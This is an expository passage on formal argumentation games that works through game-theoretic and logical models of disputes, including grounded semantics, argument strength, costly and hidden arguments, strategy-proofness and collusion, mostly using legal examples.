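# Formal argumentation games and whether the party with the stronger case prevails

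## Arguing before a judge as a game

A formal argumentation game is a mathematical model of a dispute. Two parties with opposed aims choose what to say or show, and a judge, or a rule fixed beforehand, determines who wins. Logicians, economists and computer scientists have built such models using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend partly on what others decide. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, date its start as a separate field to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

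The belief that opposed advocates bring out more information than a single informant is much older than the formal theory. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, list freedom of speech, limits on media ownership and the adversarial trial among the institutions based on it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, model the idea in economic terms: a listener who does not know the right decision draws information from two debaters who know more and want opposite decisions. Researchers in AI safety have since proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers before a human who may be unable to check either answer alone. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, describe the hope behind such arrangements, that the party on the right side will usually have more and better arguments. Whether that advantage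 leads to a win depends on the rules of the dispute.

### A dispute with three documents

A supplier sues a café owner for 1,000 euros, the price of an espresso machine. The claimant's evidence is an order form that the defendant signed on 1 March and a letter of 20 March in which he writes that he still owes her 1,000 euros for the machine. The defendant's evidence is a bank receipt for 1,000 euros that he paid her on 10 March.

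The hearing is short. The claimant goes first and hands in one of her documents. The defendant looks at it and then either shows the receipt or stays silent. The judge applies a rule that both parties know:

- If the claimant hands in the order form and the defendant stays silent, she wins.
- If he meets the order form with the receipt, he wins, since he appears to have paid.
- If she hands in the letter, she wins whatever he does, because he admitted the debt ten days after the payment, which must then have been for something else.

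The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets −1.

This is a game in extensive form, meaning a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. The claimant moves first and has two choices. The defendant then chooses, which leads to one of four endings, each with a payoff for both sides. Both parties know which documents exist, and the defendant sees the claimant's move before making his own. Game theorists call this perfect information. The judge has no move in the tree yet, because a judge who only applies a fixed rule has nothing to decide.

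Backward induction solves such a tree from the end, starting with the defendant's choice. If the claimant has handed in the order form, the defendant shows the receipt, because that brings him 1 and silence brings him −1. If she has handed in the letter, he loses whatever he does. The claimant can foresee that she would lose with the order form and win with the letter, so she hands in the letter.

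A strategy here is a plan that gives a choice for every point a player might reach, including points that never arise. The defendant has four strategies and the claimant has two. One of the defendant's is to show the receipt against the order form and stay silent against the letter.

### Equilibrium, dominance and value

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. The solution above is one, and another has the claimant hand in the letter while the defendant plans always to stay silent. Neither gains by changing strategy, since he loses to the letter anyway and she is already winning. Silence would be the wrong reply to the order form, but this mistake in his plan does him no harm only because she never hands the order form in. An equilibrium found by backward induction has no such mistakes in its unused parts, a property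 for which Turocy and von Stengel use the standard term, subgame perfection. Both equilibria lead to the same verdict in the café dispute, but in other games the outcomes differ, so it matters which equilibrium an author has in mind.

The claimant did not need to predict the defendant's plan, because the letter wins against every plan he could make, while the order form wins only if he stays silent. This makes the letter a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. Predictions based on dominant strategies are unusually safe because they need no assumptions about what the players believe about each other.

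A dominant strategy can also work against the audience. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug makers, each of which decides whether to let consumers learn how well its own drug works. If the rival reveals nothing, a firm wins 25% of consumers by revealing nothing and 20% by revealing. If the rival reveals, the firm wins 40% by revealing nothing and 34% by revealing. Revealing nothing is therefore dominant for both firms, and consumers learn nothing, although each firm would win 34% if both revealed. Rivalry alone does not guarantee disclosure. In this example, letting each firm publish tests of the other's drug would help, and this is closer to what opponents in a trial do.

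The two parties to the café dispute play a zero-sum game, meaning that their payoffs always add up to zero. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the value of such a game as a number v such that player 1 can guarantee receiving at least v and player 2 can guarantee paying at most v. It calls a strategy that ensures victory in a chess-like game a winning strategy. With the claimant as player 1, the value here is 1, and the letter is her winning strategy.

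In some games, no single choice is safe. Suppose the defendant's accountant can testify that the letter was a clerical mistake, which would defeat the letter. The defendant has time to prepare only one reply, the receipt or the accountant. If he sees the claimant's document first, he prepares the right reply and always wins, so the value falls to −1. If he must prepare before he knows which document she will bring, his two decision points form an information set, a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart and at which the player must therefore make the same choice. If the claimant brings the order form with probability p, the defendant wins with probability p by preparing the receipt and 1 − p by preparing the accountant. She should choose p = ½, since any other value lets him win more than half the time, and by the same reasoning he should also toss a coin. Each then wins half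 the time, and the value is 0. Choosing at random in this way is called a mixed strategy, and Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

The games with values of −1 and 0 had the same documents and facts, and differed only in what the defendant knew when he moved.

### What a party can show and what a party can only say

A receipt is persuasive because a defendant who has not paid does not have one. It is an example of verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake. In the formal models, the facts limit what a party can present. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, assign to each possible state of the world a set of statements that a speaker can choose from. Heckett and Conitzer do the same for two parties and add a default move, equivalent to doing nothing, so that a party with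 no evidence still has a move.

Suppose instead that the defendant has no evidence and can only say "I paid." This is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. If the judge believed the claim, every defendant would make it, whether or not he had paid, so the judge would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium of this sort, in which the listener learns nothing from the messages.

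How useful talk is without proof depends on how far the interests of speaker and listener overlap. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk is always worthless and the view that it generally leads to efficient results. If the defendant tells the judge which afternoon his accountant is free, the judge can believe him because he has no reason to lie.

Wolitzky describes a simple way for a judge to learn the truth from two speakers who both know it. The judge believes them if they agree, and otherwise chooses a decision that is at least as bad for each of them as any other. Neither speaker then gains by lying while the other is honest. But this requires a decision that is bad for both speakers, and a dispute with one winner and one loser has none, because any verdict that punishes the claimant rewards the defendant. It is therefore hard to learn the truth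 through cheap talk when the parties' interests are directly opposed, and most models of argument give the parties more than bare claims to work with, such as documents, attacks on each other's arguments, or single steps that a judge can check.

### A judge who promises and a judge who does not

So far the judge has applied a rule without choosing it. Now the judge chooses the verdict, in a version of the example without the letter and the accountant. The claimant has shown the order form. The judge does not know whether the defendant paid, but thinks from experience that 70% of defendants in this position have. A defendant who paid can get the receipt from his bank, but the time and trouble reduce his payoff by 0.2, where winning is worth 1 and losing −1. The judge wants the verdict to be right.

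If the judge decides after hearing the parties, there are two equilibria. In one, every defendant who paid fetches the receipt, because this leaves him with 0.8 and silence would leave him with −1. The judge takes silence as a sign of non-payment, and every verdict is correct. In the other, nobody fetches anything, so silence carries no information. The judge relies on the 70% chance that the defendant paid and always finds for him, which makes three verdicts in ten wrong. No defendant has a reason to give up 0.2 to fetch a receipt when he is already winning without it.

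A judge who can announce a rule in advance and keep to it avoids the bad outcome. Under the rule "no receipt, no defence", every defendant who has paid goes to the bank for a receipt. The rule is also a simple burden of proof, a rule about who loses when neither side shows decisive evidence. The ability to make such a promise is called commitment, and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In this equilibrium, one player, the leader, fixes a strategy first, and the others reply knowing it. *Evidence Games*, by Hart, Kremer and Perry, compares a judge who chooses a reward after seeing the evidence with one who commits to a reward policy beforehand. Glazer and Rubinstein call what the committed judge announces a persuasion rule, Heckett and Conitzer call it a policy, and "decision rule" covers both.

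In the receipt example, the promise only selects the better of two existing equilibria, but a promise can also produce an outcome that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of a software vendor who may inspect a customer for breach of licence. Cheating brings the customer 10 if the vendor does not inspect and −90 if the vendor does, so an inspection probability above 10% is enough to deter it. When the two choose at the same time, the only equilibrium has the vendor inspecting with probability 0.1 and the customer cheating with probability 0.2, and the vendor's average payoff is −2. If the vendor instead commits to inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time, the customer is honest and the vendor loses only the cost of the inspections, a little over 0.1 on average. But once the customer is honest, the vendor would rather not inspect. A judge who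 has promised to order an expensive check of the bank's records faces the same temptation. A court bound by statute and precedent can perhaps resist it, but a voter watching two candidates debate has made no such commitment.

Commitment matters for the judge in a way that it does not for the parties. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, the Nash and Stackelberg solutions of a zero-sum game agree, as long as the leader may commit to a mixed strategy. The claimant therefore gains nothing by announcing that she will toss a coin between her documents, and she would lose outright if she had to announce which document she would bring. This result does not cover the judge, whose aim is a correct verdict and not simply the opposite of either party's aim. Once the judge has fixed a rule, and if arguing is free, the parties play a zero-sum game with a single value, so the rule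 by itself determines each side's chance of winning. Heckett and Conitzer use this to measure how often a rule picks the wrong winner when both parties know which arguments the other has.

### What "the stronger case" means

Everyone would like the stronger case to win, but the models do not agree on what that is.

The simplest way to define the stronger case is as the one whose claim is true. If the parties dispute whether the defendant has paid for a machine, the party who is right about the payment has the stronger case, regardless of the documentary evidence. Theories of AI debate usually take this view, since the parties defend answers to a question that has a correct answer.

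Logicians more often take the stronger case to be the claim that stands when all the arguments are known. They draw the arguments as a graph, with arrows showing which argument attacks which, and work out which ones survive. In the café dispute, the receipt attacks the claim for payment and the letter attacks the receipt, so the claim survives. Economists use a similar standard, the verdict the judge would reach after learning everything the parties know.

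A third standard is the amount of evidence. In Heckett and Conitzer's running example, two economists argue over the minimum wage. One can draw on 32 historical cases and the other on 8, so by this standard the first ought to win.

Models of litigation usually measure the strength of a case by its merit, a number that expresses how far the facts and the law favour one side before either side spends money on lawyers. If both sides spend the same, the side with greater merit is more likely to win.

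These standards can give different verdicts on the same three documents. If the letter were dated 5 March instead of 20 March, the defendant would have ordered the machine on the 1st, admitted the debt on the 5th and paid on the 10th. The letter would no longer defeat the receipt, and the claim would fail once all three documents were presented. But the claimant would still hold two documents to the defendant's one, so she would win under a rule that favours the side with more evidence, despite losing under one that follows the attacks.

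A party can have the stronger case in both of these senses and still be wrong about the facts. Suppose the letter is again dated 20 March, and the defendant paid for the machine on the 10th but forgot, and wrote the letter in error. All three documents together support the claimant, and she has more of them, but she is wrong. Even the most careful judge could not reach a better decision from these documents. A proof that the stronger case wins in one sense of "stronger" therefore does not prove it for another, and a fair amount of the apparent disagreement between the models arises because they use different senses.

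### Questions to put to every model

These games differ in what the parties and the judge know. The claimant may or may not know that the receipt exists, and Heckett and Conitzer distinguish the case where each party sees the other's available arguments from the case where neither does. The judge may know how likely each state of affairs is, or may know only the rules.

In some models, a party can withhold information but cannot make false claims, while in others it can assert anything, and the opponent has to find any flaws.

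The rule for deciding the winner may follow from the attacks between arguments, which leaves no discretion to a judge, or a judge may announce it in advance. The judge may also decide at the end on whatever verdict they think best.

Arguing may also reduce a party's payoff. The 0.2 deducted for a trip to the bank was enough to create an equilibrium with three wrong verdicts in ten, and it meant that the parties' payoffs no longer added up to zero. In other models, the scarce resource is money for lawyers, time before the judge, or the computing power needed to find a reply.

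## Games on a known graph of arguments

If the stronger case is the claim that survives when all the arguments are known, we need a rule for deciding which arguments survive. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a rule that works on any argument graph. The graph records only which arguments attack which and leaves out everything else about them, including their premises and how plausible those premises are. Someone must therefore identify the attacks before applying the rule.

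Dung used the idea of defence to make precise the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The grounded set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. Each round then adds every argument that the current set defends, until a round adds nothing new. If F(S) is the collection of arguments that S defends, the grounded set is the smallest S for which F(S) = S. Enlarging S never makes it defend fewer arguments, so every graph has exactly one grounded set.

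Grossi and van der Hoek (2012), in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, use a murder trial with four arguments:

- a: The witness saw the defendant leave the scene shortly after the murder.
- b: She is short-sighted, so her evidence is unreliable. (b attacks a)
- c: She had her glasses on. (c attacks b)
- d: The scene was unlit and she was too far off to recognise anyone. (d attacks a)

Nothing attacks c or d, so both enter the set in the first round. In the second round, c defends a against b, but no argument defends a against d. The process stops at {c, d}, and the prosecution's claim fails.

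The prosecution now adds a fifth argument, e, that a street lamp was on and the witness stood close to the door. This argument attacks d. The unattacked arguments are now c and e. Between them they attack b and d, so a enters in the second round. The third round adds nothing, so the grounded set is {a, c, e}.

In some graphs every argument is attacked, so the process cannot start. In a standard example that Dung repeats, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another is that he opposed pacifism because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so the grounded set is empty. Dung also defined standards more permissive than the grounded set, under which a reasoner may adopt either argument but not both.

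### The game and why it picks the right winner

Grossi and van der Hoek turn the grounded set into a game for two players. The proponent states a claim, the opponent replies with an argument that attacks it, and the two then take turns attacking each other's last argument. A player who has no reply loses, and the proponent also loses if the dispute never ends. The game is zero-sum, and it has perfect information because both players know the graph and see every move. Whatever the graph and the claim, one of the two players has a winning strategy.

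In the four-argument trial, the opponent can answer a with b or d. If he plays b, the proponent answers with c and he has no reply. She has no reply to d, so he wins by playing it. Once e is in the graph, she can answer b with c and d with e, so she wins either way.

The proponent sometimes wins only by choosing the right reply. Dung opens his paper with two people whose countries are at war. One complains that they cannot negotiate because the other's government does not recognise his. The other makes the same complaint in return, so the two arguments attack each other. The first speaker can also argue that the other's government is a terrorist one, which attacks the second speaker's complaint. If he repeats his original complaint instead, his opponent can repeat his own, and if they continue like this forever, the first speaker loses. He wins only by making the charge of terrorism, which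 nothing attacks.

This suggests a general strategy for the proponent when her claim is in the grounded set. Whenever the opponent attacks one of her arguments, some argument that entered the set in an earlier round attacks his, and she plays it. Her arguments come from earlier and earlier rounds, so she eventually plays one that nothing attacks.

If the claim is outside the grounded set, it has at least one attacker that no argument in the set attacks, since otherwise the set would defend the claim and contain it. The opponent plays that attacker. Any argument the proponent plays in reply must also be outside the set, so the opponent can respond in the same way. He always has a reply, so either she runs out of replies or the dispute goes on forever, and he wins in both cases.

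The proponent therefore has a winning strategy exactly when her claim is in the grounded set. Grossi and van der Hoek prove this by induction. They also show that she can win within 2k further moves if her claim enters the grounded set k rounds after the unattacked arguments.

When the parties share a graph and can move freely, the rules of a dispute can guarantee that the right side wins, meaning that the proponent wins if the disputed argument is in the grounded set and the opponent wins otherwise. This depends partly on the rule about endless disputes, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent. Without that rule, a proponent could win by arguing that Nixon is a pacifist, and another could win by arguing that he is an anti-pacifist. The guarantee also assumes competent players. A defence lawyer who attacks the witness's eyesight when he could have pointed to the darkness loses a case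 he should have won. Finally, each side must know what the other could say, which is not true of the games in *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021), where the parties hold private arguments.

### Putting a number on strength

In the game for the grounded set, a claim either wins or loses. Matt and Toni (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on the Notion of Argument Strength in Abstract Argumentation*, instead score a claim from 0 to 1, using a different zero-sum game on the same kind of graph. The players choose simultaneously. The proponent chooses a set of arguments that includes the claim, and the opponent chooses any set.

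The opponent then pays the proponent an amount between 0 and 1. He pays 0 if her set contains an attack on itself, and 1 if her set is consistent and his fails to attack it. In all other cases he pays

½ × (1 + f(her attacks on his set) − f(his attacks on her set)),

where f(n) = n/(n + 1), so that each further attack counts for less than the last. The strength of the claim is the value of this game when mixed strategies are allowed.

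For the murder trial with four arguments, the choices that matter give these payments:

| Proponent's set | Opponent holds b | Opponent holds d | Opponent holds b and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| a and c | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the bottom right cell, for example, she makes one attack and he makes two, which gives ½ × (1 + ½ − ⅔), or about 0.42. The proponent never does worse by including c, and the opponent's best reply to a and c is d alone, so the strength of a is 0.25. With e in the graph, she can play a, c and e and score 0.5 against every serious attack, which raises the strength to 0.5.

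Neither player needed to randomise in that example. Now suppose the two replies cannot both be true, because the evidence for the glasses places the witness at her desk upstairs and the evidence for the lamp places her in the street. Then c and e attack each other, and the proponent has to choose between them. If she holds a and c, she gets 0.5 against b and 0.25 against d. If she holds a and e, she gets 0.25 against b and 0.5 against d. The proponent's best strategy is to toss a fair coin to choose between c and e, the opponent's is to do the same between b and d, and the strength of a is 0.375.

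Matt and Toni prove that the measure has several desirable properties. Only an unattacked argument scores 1, and only an argument that attacks itself scores 0. Adding an attack on an argument never raises its score, and every member of the grounded set scores at least ½.

Their example is a debate on capital punishment, in which four objections face the claim that it can be just. There are rebuttals to the objections that it may cause excessive pain and that life imprisonment is more compassionate, but not to the objections that it devalues human life and that a court cannot correct its errors. The claim scores about 0.17. To keep the score that low, the opponent has to use only the two unanswered objections. Raising all four against a proponent who holds both rebuttals would increase the payoff to 0.43, because a rebutted objection hurts the side that makes it.

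However, the score does not determine who wins the game for the grounded set. The claim in the five-argument trial and each of the two arguments about Nixon score 0.5, yet the proponent wins with the trial claim and loses with either claim about Nixon. The score also falls below ⅔ for any claim with two attackers, however well its side can answer them. The number of possible sets doubles with each new argument, and Matt and Toni could not compute strengths for graphs of much more than a dozen arguments.

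### A judge whose reading of the graph is uncertain

So far the parties have agreed with the judge about which attacks count. Grossi and van der Hoek return to the trial with four arguments, but suppose that the lawyers are unsure which attacks the judge will accept. The lawyers think there is a 10% chance that the judge will disregard the point about the witness's eyesight but accept that it was dark. There is a 50% chance that the judge will accept the eyesight point and the reply about the glasses, but not the darkness. There is a 40% chance that the judge will accept only the eyesight point. The prosecution's claim survives only in the 50% case.

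If the lawyers learn which judge they have before they start, each plays the right game for that judge, and the prosecution wins with probability 0.5. Grossi and van der Hoek prove the general result that the proponent's chance of winning equals the probability that her claim is in the grounded set.

When the lawyers don't know which judge they face, the prosecution's chance of winning no longer matches the chance that its claim deserves to win. Each judge ignores the moves they don't recognise and finds for whoever made the last of the remaining moves. If the defence raises the darkness, it persuades only the 10% judge. If it raises the eyesight, the prosecution answers with the glasses, and the defence persuades only the 40% judge. The defence therefore raises the eyesight, and the prosecution wins 60% of the time with a claim that deserves to win 50% of the time.

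The defence had to leave out a good argument for the 10% judge because the rules allow only one argument per turn. Grossi and van der Hoek conjecture that letting players move several arguments at once would repair the game. It does in this example. When the defence can make both objections together, it wins over the 10% judge and the 40% judge, and the prosecution is back to 50%.

### Arguments that cost something

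The players in these games care only about winning, and making a move carries no penalty. Researchers have also studied how parties behave strategically when they argue on graphs. Belardinelli, Grossi and Maudet (2015), in *Formal Analysis of Dialogues on Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, cite Procaccia and Rosenschein (2005), in *Extensive-Form Argumentation Games*, as an example. They say that the 2005 games use finite graphs and let a player attack only the other side's last argument, while their own model drops both restrictions.

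*Heuristics in Argumentation* (Riveret, Prakken and colleagues, 2008) gives each argument a cost, a benefit and a probability that the adjudicator accepts its premises. An argument succeeds if the adjudicator accepts it and none of its attackers succeeds. When premises are independent, its chance of success is therefore its chance of acceptance multiplied by each attacker's chance of failing. The parties may play several arguments in one turn, and the dispute ends if either withdraws.

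Their example concerns a flat in Rome. John Prator has bought it for a symbolic 10 euros, and a buyer will pay him 300,000 if the tenant, Rex Roll, leaves. In the example's law, a tenancy survives a change of owner if the flat was a gift or is worth less than 150,000 euros. The arguments, with their chances of acceptance, are:

- A (John, 0.6): he paid for the flat, so it was no gift and the tenancy has ended.
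- B (Rex, 0.7): the flat is worth only 120,000 euros.
- C (Rex, 0.4): a symbolic price makes the transfer a gift.
- D (John, 0.3): he will pay the previous owner 210,000 euros within ten days, which makes this a sale above the limit. (D attacks B)
- E (John, 0.6): a notary's deed records a sale. (E attacks C)

John bears the cost of D only if he wins, which reduces his gain from 300,000 to 90,000. Rex gains 2,400 euros if he stays and loses 2,400 if he has to go. The main lines of play then give these expected payoffs, in euros:

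| Arguments played | Chance that A succeeds | John | Rex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 180,000 | −480 |
| A, then B | 0.180 | 54,000 | 1,536 |
| A, then B, then D | 0.306 | 27,540 | 931 |
| A, then B and C | 0.108 | 32,400 | 1,882 |
| A, then B and C, then D | 0.184 | 16,524 | 1,519 |

If we begin with only A, B and D, nothing attacks D, and D defends A, so John's claim is in the grounded set. He would win the game for that set by answering B with D. In this game, however, his best reply to B is to say nothing. Paying would raise his chance of success from 18% to 30.6%, but the win would be worth less than a third as much. Answering with D, the logically strongest move, brings him an expected 27,540 euros, about half of what he can expect from staying silent.

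In the full game, Rex plays B and C together, and John again withholds D. John may play E, but he gains nothing by it, because C also attacks E and the rules let Rex, but not John, repeat an argument. Both equilibrium lines of play end with 32,400 euros for John and 1,882 for Rex. Riveret and colleagues then change only one rule, limiting each turn to a single argument. Rex now plays B alone, John withdraws before Rex can add C, and John's expected payoff rises to 54,000 euros.

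John has far more at stake than Rex, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and each has to consider what the other stands to gain. Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London, applies this idea to dialogues in which participants place different values on having particular arguments accepted. A proponent who knows her opponent's values can better predict his moves and choose her own accordingly.

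Costs and doubts about acceptance damage the guarantee in different ways. In the dispute over A, B and D, if the adjudicator is sure to accept every argument, John loses if he stays silent and gains 90,000 euros if he pays to play D. He therefore pays, and the claim in the grounded set wins despite the cost. If D is free but acceptance is as uncertain as before, John plays D, and his claim still fails more than two times in three. With both the cost and the uncertainty, he does not play D, the argument that would defend his claim. Under that uncertainty, he gives up once D costs about 123,500 euros, well below the 300,000 he could win. This figure is for D alone and excludes whatever else the parties spend on the case.

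## Games in which the parties hold hidden arguments

A tenant wants her deposit back. Four arguments bear on her claim:

- a: She left the flat in good order, so the landlord owes her the deposit.
- b: There is a large stain on the carpet. (b attacks a)
- c: A photograph dated the day she moved in shows the same stain. (c attacks b)
- d: The camera's clock was wrong, and she took the photograph six months later. (d attacks c)

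The tenant holds arguments a, c and d, and the landlord holds only b. On the full graph, d defeats c because nothing attacks d. So b stands, and a is outside the grounded set, the set of arguments that survives when all of them are known. By that standard the landlord has the stronger case. But in the game, the tenant states her claim (a), the landlord points to the stain (b), and she produces the photograph (c). The landlord cannot reply because only the tenant holds d, so she wins by not playing it.

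If both parties had seen the whole graph, the landlord would have played d himself. Here only the tenant knows about the camera, and the tenant would lose by mentioning it. A suspicious judge might draw conclusions from what the tenant leaves unsaid, but not under a rule that decides the game only by the arguments played.

Grossi and van der Hoek found another way for a game's outcome to differ from the grounded set. In their trial with three possible judges, the lawyers have the same arguments and beliefs, and are unsure only which attacks the judge will accept. That uncertainty alone does not cause the difference, as another of their examples shows. One politician argues for tax cuts and the other for better public services. Both believe that 70% of the public sees no conflict between the two, while the other 30% thinks the case for services defeats the case for tax cuts. The advocate of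 tax cuts wins over 70%, the share for whom her claim is in the grounded set, whether or not the politicians know which listeners they face.

The trial went wrong because the lawyers did not know their judge and could make only one argument per turn. The remedy suggested for the trial, allowing several arguments per turn, would not help the landlord, who does not have argument d to play.

### When it pays to reveal everything

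In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) look for conditions under which parties would disclose what they know. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that produce it when everyone acts in their own interest. Here the desired outcome is the grounded set of the graph that contains everyone's arguments. All parties choose which of their own arguments to submit and submit them at the same time, and the judge computes the grounded set of the submitted arguments. A party can hide arguments but cannot invent them, because a checker would catch the invention and exclude the party.

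Such a procedure is strategy-proof if handing in everything is a dominant strategy for every party, so that nobody can gain by hiding an argument, whatever the others do. The procedure is not strategy-proof in the deposit dispute, because the tenant loses if she hands in all three of her arguments but wins if she keeps d back.

Whether a party gains by hiding an argument depends on what it wants. Rahwan and Larson assume that each party wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, as a politician might if every rejected point damaged their reputation. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, assume instead that each party cares about a single argument, its focal argument, and uses the others only to support it. The tenant does better by hiding d under either assumption. Her claim is then accepted, and she has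 two accepted arguments, a and c, whereas full disclosure leaves her with only d.

Both papers state their conditions in terms of indirect attack. One argument indirectly attacks another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. The chain from d to c to b to a has three attacks, so d indirectly attacks the tenant's claim. Rahwan and colleagues prove that the procedure is strategy-proof if no party holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks its own focal argument. Then adding one of your own arguments can never push your claim out of the grounded set, so withholding any of them gains you nothing. For parties who want as many of their arguments accepted as possible, the condition is that none of a party's arguments directly or indirectly attacks another of that party's arguments.

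These conditions are sufficient, but a party may have nothing to gain from hiding arguments even when the conditions fail. Suppose the tenant also has a letter in which the landlord promised to replace the carpet anyway. The letter attacks b, so her claim is accepted even if she admits that the photograph is worthless. Rahwan and colleagues give a similar example to show that their condition for focal arguments is not necessary. Rahwan and Larson claim that their condition is necessary when parties want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, but their proof relies on a single graph in which a party gains by hiding. If we take the arguments each party holds as given, the tenant with the letter is a counterexample. Her d attacks her own c, yet full disclosure gets three of her arguments accepted (a, d and the letter), and no selection could do better, since c and d are never accepted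 together.

Even so, the conditions come close to requiring that nobody has anything damaging to disclose. A party can also violate them without noticing, because the chain may run through other people's arguments. Rahwan and colleagues show that a party can gain by hiding arguments. In their example, one party holds only the first and last arguments in a chain of four, and these look compatible until two other parties supply the two in between.

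If parties can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues need a second condition, that no argument a party lacks may defend its focal argument, directly or through a longer chain. Otherwise the party would be tempted to invent such an argument. In the deposit dispute, d, the claim that the photograph is more recent than its date suggests, defends the landlord's b. The landlord does better if he asserts d without any grounds, and in this case the bluff happens to produce the right verdict.

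Changing the order in which the parties speak would not solve the tenant's problem. A second tenant might have the same claim and the same photograph, but a camera that was working properly, and she ought to win. The first tenant can say everything the second would say and withhold the rest. Any procedure that relies on what the parties choose to reveal must therefore decide both cases the same way, so it will wrongly decide either for the first tenant or against the second.

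### Finding a winning move

*Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) studies a game in which the parties take turns adding arguments to a common stock. A party may add several arguments at once but cannot withdraw any. Each of the proponent's moves must leave her claim in the grounded set, and each of the opponent's moves must leave it outside. A party who cannot make such a move loses.

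At every turn the proponent faces what Maher calls the Desired Outcome problem, which is to decide whether she can bring her claim into the grounded set by adding a set of her unplayed arguments. She knows the arguments played so far, her own unplayed arguments, and the attacks among all of these. The opponent's hidden arguments don't affect the answer, because the problem concerns a single move.

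Maher proves that this problem is NP-complete. Computing the grounded set is a quick way to check a proposed set of arguments, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a set that passes this check in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, such as satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds.

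The proof translates satisfiability into a dispute. In a simple version, the claim faces a number of objections, and on each of several matters the proponent can give either of two accounts that attack each other, such as that she was at home or that she was out. Each account answers some of the objections. Giving both accounts of a matter does not help her, because neither then enters the grounded set. She therefore has to choose accounts that together answer every objection, which is the satisfiability problem in another form. With 30 matters, there are more than a billion combinations.

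According to Maher, Governatori and colleagues obtained such results in 2014 for two systems of rule-based argument. Maher's version starts from plain argument graphs and also applies to many other systems. The opponent's problem, keeping the claim out of the grounded set, is also NP-complete, so the difficulty does not by itself favour either side.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so most real disputes may still be easy to solve, as the deposit dispute is. If none of the proponent's arguments indirectly attacks her own claim, she only has to check what happens when she plays them all. The search becomes difficult only when her arguments undermine one another, as the competing accounts do, which is also when she may want to hide some of them.

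But the result does show that a party with the stronger case can also lose by failing to find a winning combination among the arguments she holds. Playing well also requires planning ahead, because an argument that wins this turn may attack another that she will need later. Maher's problem is hard even without such planning.

### Lawyers who help the other side

The parties in Maher's game may have representatives, and Maher considers two ways these representatives can be corrupt. In espionage, one side learns the other's hidden arguments and uses them to plan. In collusion, the two sides agree beforehand who will win and then act out a dispute that looks genuine.

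Collusion is easy to picture in a variant of the murder trial. The prosecution's witness saw the defendant leave, and the prosecution can show that she was wearing her glasses. The defence lawyer has two objections, that she is short-sighted and that the scene was too dark. He also knows that a street lamp was on. An honest defender would raise the darkness, say nothing about the lamp, and win, because the prosecution has no answer. A bribed one tells the court that the witness is so short-sighted that she could not have recognised anyone even by the light of the street lamp. The prosecution produces the glasses. The defence can no longer use the darkness, because its own lawyer has told the court about the lamp. Each move has answered the one before it, so the record shows nothing improper. (The prosecution's claim does survive on the full graph, so in this case the betrayal leads to the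 right verdict.)

Maher asks whether computational difficulty protects against such schemes. The idea comes from the study of elections, where Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick argued in 1989 that a voting system is safer if it is hard to work out how to manipulate it. Maher calls the game resistant to a form of corruption if exploiting that corruption is harder, in the worst case, than finding an ordinary move. This relies on the standard assumption that certain classes of problems that seem to differ in difficulty actually do.

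Under the grounded set, the game is resistant to both collusion and spying. Colluders have to find a series of legitimate moves and also make sure that the losing side ends with no winning reply among its remaining arguments. That second check puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. A spy has to find a plan that works against every possible reply at every turn. This problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

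Whether the difficulty of rigging a dispute discourages collusion depends on the standard for accepting arguments. Maher also considers stable sets, whose arguments don't attack one another but do attack every argument outside the set. One graph can have several stable sets. If the proponent needs her claim to be in all of them, finding an honest move is as hard as rigging the dispute, so the difficulty no longer discourages collusion. If she needs it in more than half, rigging is again harder than honest play. Espionage is harder than honest play in both cases.

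This is a weak safeguard in practice, because a worst-case result does not stop a corrupt lawyer who has an easy case, and the remark about the street lamp required no computation.

### Whether the better-informed party wins

Hidden arguments might do little damage if the party who knows more usually won. Testing this idea requires a definition of knowing more, and Caminada and Sakama compare three in *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness*. We number the arguments in their examples as a chain, so that argument 2 attacks argument 1, the claim, argument 3 attacks argument 2, and so on. The claim survives exactly when the chain has an odd number of arguments. They assume that anyone who knows two arguments can see whether one attacks the other.

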